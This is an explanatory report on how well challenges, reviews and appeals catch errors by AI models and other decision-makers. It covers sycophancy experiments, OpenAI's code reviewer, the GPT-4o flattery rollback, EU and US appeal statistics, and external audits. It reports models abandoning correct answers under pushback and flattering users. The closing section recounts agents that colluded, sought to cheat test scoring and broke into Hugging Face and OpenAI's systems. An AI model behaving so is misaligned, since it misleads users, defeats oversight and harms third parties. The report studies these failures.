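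GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 started with almost the same accuracy. GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its right answers after the mild question, which barely affected Claude. After the flat contradiction, Claude lost 71% of its right answers and GPT-5.2 lost 23%. Testing only one wording would therefore have given the wrong ranking for the other. Gains were small in every case, and no objection led a model to correct more than 18 answers. Based on the models' rates after "Are you sure?", break-even accuracy is about 95% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 14% for GPT-5.2.

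Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 abandoned many right answers when challenged, even though both tended to report higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones. Asking the models how confident they were therefore did not reveal this problem.

*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested a longer series of challenges. The researchers took factual multiple-choice questions that nine reasoning models had answered correctly and sent each model eight objections in a row, in random order. Eight of the nine kept their right answers more consistently than GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS wavered at least once on 30 of its 621 right answers, while Claude 4.5 wavered on 347 of 664. When a model gave in, it most often returned to the right answer after two or more wrong replies, which would not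 help a user who had already left the conversation.

GPT-5.2 wavered on 13% of its right answers in that experiment, even after eight objections. In Saadat and Nemzer's experiment, it gave up 54% of its right answers after a single "Are you sure?" Its answers to factual questions may have been easier to defend than its answers to difficult mathematics problems, and the researchers may have used different settings. Either way, how often a model gives in on one test is a poor guide to how it will behave on another. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

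The type of objection also affected how likely models were to give in. Suggesting a particular wrong answer was the most or second most effective tactic against every model that Li and colleagues tested. Claiming to be an expert was generally the least effective. Claude 4.5 was especially likely to give in when the user said that most people disagreed with it.

A coherent argument for a wrong answer can sway even models that hold firm when a user merely expresses doubt. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) let models answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then argued for a wrong option without obvious social pressure. The seven leading models tested abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. Attributing the argument to the model itself raised this share by 7.1 percentage points on average. When the researchers collected arguments from several models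 and used the most effective one for each question, the share rose by up to 23.6 points over that for a model's own arguments. A determined opponent could achieve this, but ordinary users would rarely be so persuasive.

Persistent doubt may even lead models to abandon right answers more readily than wrong ones. In *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) put ten models through four rounds of pushback on medical questions, from mild confusion to open scepticism. On 1,000 questions about biomedical research, which the models had to answer with yes, no or maybe, GPT-5 abandoned 88.4% of its right answers and 68.4% of its wrong ones. This is the opposite of the FlipFlop result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model that gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones.

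The "maybe" option may explain part of this. Kim, Luo and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's models tended to choose "maybe" and keep it, and a user's doubts give little reason to abandon an answer that already expresses doubt. If many of the wrong first answers were "maybe", the models would have kept them for that reason. Another model, o4-mini, wrote the objections and decided whether each answer had changed. On open-ended diagnoses, which had no "maybe" option, the three Gemini models kept more than 80% of their first answers through all four rounds, while Claude Haiku 4.5 kept 4.7%.

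### Objections that name no answer

An objection can both tell the model that it is wrong and supply another answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the two. In the main experiment, the small open model Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions in a few words each and got 119 right. Tran then continued each conversation in several ways.

After an empty challenge such as "I think that's wrong," the model changed 71 of its 119 right answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12 of its 81 wrong answers, so accuracy fell from 59.5% to 30%. When the message stated the correct answer without any accusation, the model corrected 57 of the 81. When it stated a plausible wrong answer, the model changed 77 of the 119 right answers to wrong ones. Asking the model to answer again, without saying that it was wrong, corrected none of the wrong answers and led it to change five right ones to wrong.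 The pattern held across 27 everyday rewordings of the messages and also appeared with other models and sets of questions. The model mostly followed whatever answer the user named, and an objection that named none seemed only to make its answers less stable.

Tran's result looks very different from Lee's, where an empty objection led to far more corrections of wrong answers and far less caving on right ones. Tran asked for short answers, which could explain the low correction rate, since Tran's rate of about 15% is close to the 12.3% that Lee measured with replies of at most 96 tokens. But reply length cannot explain Tran's cave rate of about 60%, because the rate for Lee's short replies was 8.4%.

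The format of the questions may explain more. A model that abandons a wrong answer to a four-option question and picks another option at random has a one in three chance of being right, but it has almost no chance of guessing the answer to an open trivia question. The right answer is also among the options the model sees when it reconsiders. The two experiments also used different models, and the results for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro show how much that can matter. Separating these causes would require giving the same model the same questions in both formats, with short and long replies. Tran did not test whether step-by-step reconsideration would correct more errors.

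### What people notice

Whether challenging a model helps depends on users as well as the model, because users must object to wrong answers often enough. They often lack the knowledge to do so, and a wrong answer can mislead them further, as mistaken AI verdicts misled the raters in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Yang and colleagues, who study where sycophancy comes from, cite experiments in which sycophantic models misled novices at problem-solving and made people overconfident.

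*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) reports an experiment with 300 people on the reverse case, in which the user states something false and the model has to object. The researchers recruited English, German and Chinese speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each participant read five replies to a student who had asked for study resources and mentioned a false statement, for example about biology or history. One group read replies that explicitly called the statement false, a second read replies that only hinted at a problem, a third read replies that affirmed the statement before hinting at a problem, and a fourth read replies that only affirmed it.

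To hide the purpose of the study, the researchers asked participants to pick out useful search terms from each reply. Participants also rated the statement's accuracy before and after reading the reply. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably moved these ratings in the right direction. Even then, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate only 46.7% of the time, and German speakers 43.8%. With hints alone, the figures were 28.7% and 28.6%. Among Chinese speakers, only replies that first affirmed the statement changed the ratings significantly, which the researchers had not expected. Chinese participants had more education on average, so language may not be the cause of the difference.

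Part of the difficulty is that the objection is easy to overlook. Replies to requests of this kind averaged nearly 47 lines, and only two or three of those lines contained any pushback. The researchers also tested seven models on such requests, and about 65% of the replies objected to the false statement. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that objected said outright that the statement was false. Starting the reply with "Wait a minute" made the models object more often, but they also objected to some true statements. Similarly, in Tsui's experiments, "Wait" made models correct their own errors more often.

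The participants were not trying to catch mistakes, so the experiment is closer to ordinary use than one that asks people to look for errors. But every statement was false, and many were too technical for a layperson to judge. The experiment also did not measure how often people notice a model's mistakes or would object to them. People who miss an error that the reply points out will probably miss many it does not mention. That casts doubt on whether users could object to wrong answers six times as often as to right ones, as the hypothetical model would require.

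### Reasons, sources and fresh conversations

When users suspect a mistake, how they object makes a considerable difference. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, had eight models answer multiple-choice questions and give their reasoning. They paired each answer with a different one given by another model, choosing the pairs so that the original answer was right in about half of them and the other answer was right in the rest. They then either presented the other answer as a user's objection, in one of several forms, or showed the model both answers side by side and asked it to choose.

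| Form of the challenge | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both answers side by side | 55.7% | 31.1% | 64% |
| Full argument from a user | 66.4% | 45.2% | 59% |
| Argument with half its sentences missing | 51.9% | 34.3% | 60% |
| Answer alone, presented for assessment | 31.7% | 16.4% | 66% |
| "Are you sure?" and another answer | 64.5% | 42.5% | 60% |
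| Short comment on where the reasoning went wrong | 58.8% | 38.1% | 61% |
| Flat statement of what the answer should be | 92.9% | 75.7% | 55% |

These figures are averages over the eight models, and the last column applies Lee's rule to them. Models were persuaded by the same full argument 56.1% of the time when it came from a user, but 43.6% of the time when they judged it side by side with their own. For Llama-3.3-70B, the rates were 86.0% and 56.5%. Every model except GPT-4o mini yielded more often in conversation.

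Models were more likely to accept a formally worded objection when it included reasons, whether or not the objection was right. They also responded somewhat to the quality of the argument. A separate model scored each argument out of 25 in a sample of 319 pairs. On average, successful objections scored 0.89 points higher than the original reasoning, and unsuccessful ones scored 2.58 points lower.

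Flatly asserting an answer, without giving reasons, was the most persuasive challenge, but it overturned right and wrong answers at nearly the same rate. The results for formal objections may have differed partly because those objections included an instruction to consider the model's earlier analysis, and the flat assertions did not.

Kim and Khashabi recommend the side-by-side comparison because it has the largest gap between wrong answers corrected and right answers lost, 24.6 percentage points. For a model that is usually right, keeping right answers matters more, and by Lee's rule the bare answer presented for assessment does slightly better because it changes few answers. None of the seven forms has a break-even accuracy above 66%, so a user who disputed every answer in any of these ways would do more harm than good on questions that these models usually get right.

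Giving the model a source can be more effective, if the source contains the answer. Tran took questions that models still got wrong when asked to answer again, and added one sentence retrieved from documents about the question. Across four models, a sentence containing the correct answer fixed 67% to 76% of these errors, while the best available sentence without it fixed only 2% to 12%. Sentences without the answer also turned 22% to 70% of right answers into wrong ones, so an irrelevant citation may be worse than none. The sentence that the search ranked first fixed about a quarter of the errors, because it often didn't contain the answer.

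Starting a new conversation can help, depending on what the user includes in it. When Tran put the original question to Qwen2.5-7B in a fresh chat, the model corrected none of its 81 persistent errors. Tran had set the model always to choose the most probable next word, so the same question was almost certain to produce much the same answer. A commercial assistant usually varies its wording, so it might occasionally do better. Kim and Khashabi, by contrast, gave their models two competing answers to compare, with no user to agree with. Khullar and colleagues likewise found that a fresh context made models less lenient towards their own work.

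The evidence favours quoting a source that states the answer. A user without such a source does best to put both answers into a new conversation, without saying whose they are, and ask which is better supported. Arguing in the original chat is riskier, because a bad argument may change the model's answer. No experiment has compared these methods on the same questions. Quoting a source is also of limited use, because a user who can recognise a source that contains the answer hardly needs the model to change its response.

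## What deployed systems record: automated reviewers, user ratings and appeals

Companies that run deployed AI systems record how real people respond to them, such as whether a programmer edited the code after a review comment, whether a user clicked a thumbs-up, or whether someone appealed a decision and won. These records cover millions of cases under ordinary conditions. But in most of those cases nobody has established the right answer, so the records measure people's reactions rather than the number of mistakes. In experiments, by contrast, simulated users are set up to object to answers that researchers have already marked right or wrong.

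### A code reviewer in daily use

Programmers usually submit changes to a shared program as a "pull request", which a colleague reads before it becomes part of the program. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an automated reviewer that OpenAI has added to this step. OpenAI trained it as part of its Codex models, which also write code. It reviews every pull request inside the company, and by October 2025 it was handling more than 100,000 a day from outside. CriticGPT influenced its design, but this reviewer can also search all of a program's files and run the code.

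When GPT-5 reviewed only the changed lines of a program, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. When it could also read the other files and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. Experienced engineers hired by OpenAI judged the comments on recent changes to popular open-source programs.

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make comments with a high value of

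P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

P(correct) is the probability that the comment is right, and P(incorrect) is the probability that it is wrong. C_saved is the cost fixing the problem would avoid, C_human verification is the cost of checking the comment, and C_false alarm is the damage a wrong comment does.

Suppose that fixing a bug now saves 120 minutes of later work, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves 60 − 10 − 10 = 40 minutes on average. At 20%, the result is 24 − 10 − 16 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should not make the comment. The break-even probability is about 21%. Even a comment that is certain to be right may not be worth making. If correcting a typo in someone's private notes saves two minutes but the comment takes ten to check, the author loses eight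 minutes.

By this formula, a very serious bug would justify a comment even if the bug is unlikely to be real. If the bug would cost 10,000 minutes, a warning with a 1% chance of being right is worth about 70 minutes. A reviewer that applied the formula to each comment separately might therefore raise many false alarms about serious but unlikely bugs.

OpenAI nevertheless put precision before recall, because programmers stop using a tool that is slow or noisy. Trębacz and colleagues accepted a modest loss of recall in exchange for precision. The formula scores each comment separately, so it omits this loss of trust unless the operator includes it in the formula's term for false alarms. Programmers can shift the balance with written instructions to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many problems as possible, or something in between.

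When an automated check scores code that a model writes in training, OpenAI would rather it raise false alarms than miss errors, because no programmer has to read the alarms. The check can also use information that a reviewer of real code lacks, such as exactly what the code was supposed to do. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a single critic used for both training and reviewing real code could fail at both.

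### Comments, edits and bugs

The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people. Because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, its reviews of Codex's code are a form of self-critique. OpenAI watches for signs that the model is learning to write code that evades its own review. It has no direct measure of this, so it compares the reviewer's results on code written by Codex and by people, and concludes that the reviewer remains "similarly effective" on both.

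The edit rates are weak evidence for that conclusion because they cover only the comments the reviewer made, so missed bugs don't affect them. If the model missed twice as many bugs in its own code as in other people's, authors could still act on 46% of its comments. The reviewer made no comment on 64% of AI-written pull requests, and the published figures don't show how many of those contained bugs.

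An edit does not prove there was a bug, either. A programmer may accept a harmless suggestion because that is quicker than disputing it, especially since Codex often makes the edit. A programmer may also ignore a correct comment or postpone the fix. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz recalls several times thinking that a comment was wrong and finding, after an hour's work, that it was right. Even the experienced engineers OpenAI hired found it hard to judge comments on code they did not maintain. More than 80% of reactions to the comments are positive, but that figure covers only the people who chose to react.

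OpenAI also ran a controlled test of recall, using problems that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. The test varied how much reasoning the new reviewer could do before it answered. Even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, the reviewer found a large share of the serious problems, which supports the idea that checking can take less computation than producing. But recall was consistently lower on AI-written code than on human-written code, and it fell faster on AI-written code as the reviewer was allowed less reasoning. An operator who limits reasoning to save money would therefore lose the most protection on AI-written code, which people are least likely to have read closely.

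The test probably overstates the reviewer's ability, because it includes only problems that an earlier model could find and a person could recognise. It also cannot score new problems that the reviewer finds when it has more time, because nobody has checked whether they are real.

OpenAI worries that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee, and Trębacz has already seen people begin to rely on the reviewer in this way. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer accepted code changes now need bug fixes later. This would be better evidence than edits or reactions because it concerns bugs that escaped review, but they give no figures, and other changes in how OpenAI writes code could have contributed. All of these results come from OpenAI, which built the reviewer and sells access to it.

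### User ratings as a training signal

ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down beneath a reply. A thumbs-down doesn't identify a flaw that someone else could check, so it isn't a critique in itself, but an operator can collect millions of clicks and train a model on them. OpenAI used these clicks to train an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

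OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation of how an update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

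Adding a new signal can push a model towards flattery even when the old signal has no fault. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the honest answer 6 and the flattering one 9. If the main signal counts for 80%, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.6 to 6.6. If each signal counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 7, and training pushes the model towards flattery. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its real weights.

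User approval then misled OpenAI a second time. Before release, the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the new version. But the test was not an independent layer of oversight in this respect, because it relied on the same user judgement as the training and so would tend to miss the same flaw.

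OpenAI also ran automated evaluations. The results were generally good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh these vague doubts against the favourable numbers, and it released the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

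The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and internal signals, including user feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. User feedback had helped cause the problem and also helped expose it. OpenAI does not specify whether the feedback that alerted it consisted of clicks or complaints. The difference matters because users who enjoy being flattered have no reason to click thumbs-down, whereas users who complain can describe the fault.

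OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release approval process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and user tests looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try new versions earlier, give more weight to testers who talk with the model, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on ratings, and it still described a thumbs-down as a usually reliable sign that something had gone wrong.

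The explanation is plausible, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and published no measurements, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. Training the same update with and without the thumbs signal would test this. Yang and colleagues found that three small open models were already sycophantic before any training on preferences, which fits OpenAI's suggestion that the ratings amplified an existing tendency.

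### Complaints to online platforms

An appeal takes more effort than clicking a rating, because the user objects to a particular decision, usually with a reason, and someone has to answer. The largest public records of appeals cover social media, online marketplaces and health insurance. People or simple rules made many of the decisions in these records, so the records are evidence about how appeals work, not about how often language models are wrong.

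The European Union's Digital Services Act lets users complain to a platform when it removes their post, suspends their account, or leaves up a post they reported. The platform must not decide these complaints by automated means alone. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users have contested 165 million decisions since the law took effect, and platforms have reversed 30% of them.

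Individual platforms differ widely from that average. Maynard's analysis *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, published on a personal website, used the platforms' official reports for the second half of 2025. Platforms at least partly reversed their decisions in 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints for which they reported an outcome. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the clothing marketplace SHEIN. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

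A platform's reversal rate may reflect how often its first decisions are wrong or how readily its reviewers admit and correct errors. Platforms can also suspend people who repeatedly file baseless complaints, which might discourage good complaints as well as weak ones. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions in those six months.

These figures also don't give the share of decisions that people contest. Dividing the complaints by the more than 3.7 billion restrictions that the European Commission's public database has counted in six months would suggest a share of only 1% or 2%. But Maynard points out in *DSA Transparency Database* that a few marketplaces dominate the database. Google Shopping alone can remove hundreds of millions of product listings in a month. The database also leaves out decisions to keep a reported post online, although people can complain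 about those.

Platforms' own measures of accuracy are hard to interpret. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined the reports of eight large platforms. Facebook reported 100% accuracy, 96% precision and 52% recall for its automated moderation. These figures can all be true if few posts break the rules. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million do, and the system removes 520 of them along with 22 harmless posts. It has handled 99.95% of the posts correctly, which rounds to 100%, but missed almost half of the violations. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' posts and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so large that the two figures may be based on different definitions.

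Trujillo and colleagues also found that the reports often contradict the public database. YouTube reported about 30 million actions it had taken on its own initiative against content for breaking its rules, but the database contained only 170,000. According to X's entries, it made nearly all its decisions without automation and on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. Outsiders therefore can't reliably separate appeals against automated decisions from appeals against human ones.

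### Outside reviewers without the evidence

Users can also take a dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified. The European Commission reports that these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. In the second half of the year, by Maynard's count, users submitted 14,989 disputes about all the large platforms, about one for every 3,000 complaints the platforms had decided. The bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided.

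Maynard suggests that stronger cases may be more likely to reach these bodies, or that platforms may judge their own decisions too generously. Missing evidence may also explain much of the result. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one of the busiest of these bodies from April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre asks the platform for the disputed content, and if it receives nothing within 30 days, it may decide in the user's favor by default.

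| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Platform supplied no content, user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |
| Centre saw the content and overturned the decision | 1,714 | 17% |
| Centre saw the content and upheld the decision | 1,193 | 12% |

Platforms lost 88% of these cases, counting default decisions as losses, and 59% of the cases in which the Centre saw the content. The higher figure partly reflects how often platforms failed to cooperate.

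The problem is worst for suspended accounts. More than 5,000 of these disputes were eligible for review, but by the end of March the Centre had received the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It overturned 35% of those suspensions. Even this lower rate may be misleading, because platforms might be more willing to send evidence when they expect to win. Some platforms told the Centre that they could not find the content, and others sent only the user's profile text. In the Courthouse News article *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system*, the Centre's chief executive said that platforms often blame "operational limitations".

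Other bodies have had similar trouble. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the Berlin-based body User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded cases. But in cases where User Rights needed to see restricted content, it made 66% of its decisions without the necessary information, nearly all of them in the user's favour. Some of the article's contributors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so all of them have an interest in the growth of dispute settlement.

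A favourable decision does not guarantee a remedy either, because platforms must engage with these bodies in good faith but need not follow their decisions. In User Rights' cases, TikTok ended up handling the content as the body had recommended nearly 90% of the time, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. In December 2025 a Czech photographer contested Facebook's removal of an artistic nude that had been blurred to comply with Facebook's rules. Appeals Centre Europe overturned the removal, and Meta restored the photograph in March 2026. But when the Centre found that a video with a false AI-generated voice-over about the war in Ukraine broke TikTok's rules, TikTok left it online for at least several weeks.

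Results also depend on who brings the dispute. Advocacy groups sent the Centre large batches of posts that platforms had left up, partly to document patterns of hate speech. In more than 1,000 such cases from three groups, the Centre overturned the platform's decision 68% of the time. These groups know the rules and choose posts that they think break them, so the rate among all reported posts could be much lower. But skilled complainants don't always succeed when they complain directly to platforms. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question to the Commission from a member of the European Parliament, cites a test by the campaign group HateAid. Platforms upheld 24% of the group's complaints about rejected reports in 2024, but only 7.2% in 2025.

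### Appeals against health insurers

American health insurers publish the number of decisions that people could have appealed, which the platforms' records lack. Under "prior authorization", a doctor must ask the insurer to approve a treatment before the patient receives it. Insurers increasingly use software, including AI, for these decisions, but the published figures do not separate automated denials from human ones.

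Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of the US public insurance scheme for older people. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health-policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000, at least in part. Nearly all of the other 3.7 million were never appealed.

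The table compares this with traditional Medicare, a government-run program that requires prior authorization for only a few services, and with private plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Decisions | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% |
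| Traditional Medicare, 2022, all services | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% |
| – ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| – certain outpatient hospital services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| – certain medical equipment | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |

The marketplace figures come from KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) and concern a different kind of decision, whether to pay for care that the patient has already received. Insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, and customers appealed at least 262,982 of them. Appeals reversed about one denial in 1,000. Many of the denials may not have needed an appeal, because 25% of the recorded reasons were administrative, such as a duplicate claim or missing information, and a provider can sometimes correct such a claim and resubmit it.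 Only 5% of the reasons concerned medical necessity.

Many people also don't know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers, and 34% of those with marketplace plans, believed they had a right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert. In the 2024 data, customers sought outside review of only about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and 43% in marketplace plans. The Medicare Advantage figure leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so the drop from 80.7% does not show that appeals became less successful. Most of the insurers' reports also omit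 the number of appeals, so nobody can calculate the share of all denials they reversed in 2025.

The design of the appeal system may explain part of the difference between the schemes. In Medicare Advantage, if an insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. This does not happen in the other two schemes. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review may lead Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more carefully. If so, outside review improves decisions that the outside reviewer never sees. But the schemes differ in many other ways, and no one has tested this explanation by adding automatic review to a scheme that lacks it.

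### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

The Medicare Advantage overturn rate of about four in five applies only to denials that people chose to appeal, so it may not match the error rate among all denials. A doctor with strong evidence has more reason to appeal than one who expected a refusal. The successful appeals may include most of the wrong denials or only a small share of them.

We first assume that every successful appeal corrects a wrong denial and every failed appeal confirms a correct one. At the 2024 rates, people appeal 115 of every 1,000 denials, winning 93 and losing 22. All four situations in the next table would produce these numbers.

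| Wrong denials in 1,000 | Share of wrong denials appealed | Share of right denials appealed |
|---|---|---|
| 93 | 100% | 2% |
| 200 | 46% | 3% |
| 500 | 19% | 4% |
| 807 | 12% | 12% |

In the first row, everyone with a good case appeals, so the unappealed denials are all correct. In the last row, people appeal at random, so the unappealed denials are wrong as often as the appealed ones. The error rate could be even higher if the people with the best cases were the least able to appeal. In the extreme case, where every unappealed denial is wrong, it would be 978 in 1,000. The appeal figures therefore narrow the error rate only to somewhere between 9% and 98%.

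The same uncertainty affects estimates of how useful user challenges are. The invented example with 10,000 answers assumed that users challenge 10% of the flawed answers and win 80% of those challenges. The Medicare Advantage rates are almost identical, but the 11.5% appeal rate covers all denials, including correct ones. As the table shows, the appeal rate for wrong denials could be about the same or several times higher.

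Comparing appeal rates doesn't settle whether people appeal their strongest cases first. If they do, overturn rates should be highest where appeals are rarest. Traditional Medicare partly fits this pattern, since patients rarely appealed denials of equipment but won most of those appeals. Among Medicare Advantage insurers, Kaiser doesn't fit it, since people appealed only 1.6% of its denials and won 51% of those appeals, both the lowest rates in KFF's comparison. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its denials may differ from other insurers' in ways the figures don't capture.

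Even the lower limit of 9% depends on the assumption that a reversal corrects a mistake. KFF points out that the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied only on appeal. In that case, the insurer's first decision was reasonable given what it knew, although the patient still had to wait for care. In the European disputes, a reversal by default doesn't show whether the platform was right. Upheld decisions can also be wrong, particularly when the company reviews itself.

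Changes in appeal figures over time can be more informative than a single rate. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* uses Meta's appeal figures to investigate a sudden rise in the company's enforcement actions. If Meta had started removing more innocent posts, we might expect both the number of appeals and their success rate to rise. Steady figures would be evidence against that explanation, unless people had also become less willing to appeal.

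Estimating directly how often uncontested decisions are wrong requires someone to examine a sample of them. If independent doctors reviewed 400 randomly chosen unappealed denials, with the full medical records, and found 80 wrong, the error rate among unappealed denials would be about 20%, give or take four percentage points. OpenAI could likewise estimate how much its automated reviewer misses by having engineers search for problems in a random sample of the pull requests on which the reviewer made no comment.

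## Case reports of review by outside evaluators and governments

Europe's dispute bodies often had to decide without seeing the content in dispute. Outside evaluators of AI models face a similar difficulty, because the developer controls access to the models, the records and the staff who can explain them. What a review can achieve therefore depends on what the developer lets the evaluators see, who pays for the work, who decides what they may publish, and whether anyone has to act on their findings.

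### An ordinary evaluation

Usually a developer gives an outside group access to a model around the time of its release, and the group runs its own tests and publishes the results with the developer's agreement. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the purpose as confirming, or adding evidence to, claims about a model's critical capabilities and safeguards. The company also hopes outsiders will notice its blind spots. But evaluators who start from the company's claims may never test for risks those claims don't cover.

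METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 on fairly typical terms. According to METR (2026), OpenAI supplied the final model and a "railfree" version with fewer restrictions, along with the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and updated answers to a risk questionnaire. METR signed a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post before publication. METR disclosed this condition at the top of the post, so readers know that OpenAI could have removed something, but not whether it did.

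Government testers also depend on a company's consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's work with the American and British governments' AI testing bodies under voluntary agreements.

### METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were supposed to work separately on a test of hacking skill. They found a way to communicate, and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat the test's automated scoring. METR was already calling for independent investigations of such incidents. It wanted investigators to establish the facts, then look for root causes, such as training runs that had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could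 take weeks or months.

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to a narrower investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the agreement and the findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They had seven questions to answer, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to conceal their actions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misconduct.

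The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or whether its planned remedies were adequate. It also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers could therefore establish much of what had happened, but their mandate did not include assessing whether it would happen again.

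The reviewers got better access because they complained that their data was incomplete. OpenAI had first planned a two-day visit. On that visit and the next, the reviewers worked with about 285 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to find the agents that attacked Hugging Face and miss those that did not. After the reviewers objected, OpenAI invited them back a third time and supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The reviewers concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack, a proportion they could not have estimated from the first set of transcripts.

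They also tested whether the new set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, looked for the agent that had written each one, and judged that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. This is a good check, but it could have missed a gap affecting both the messages and the transcripts, since OpenAI supplied both. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

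OpenAI did not pay for the review. METR's policy forbids payment for such work but allows free use of a company's models, and the reviewers estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. They needed the models because of the volume of material. If each transcript held a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and more than 30 years of full-time work to read 1,300. Many of the transcripts were several times longer.

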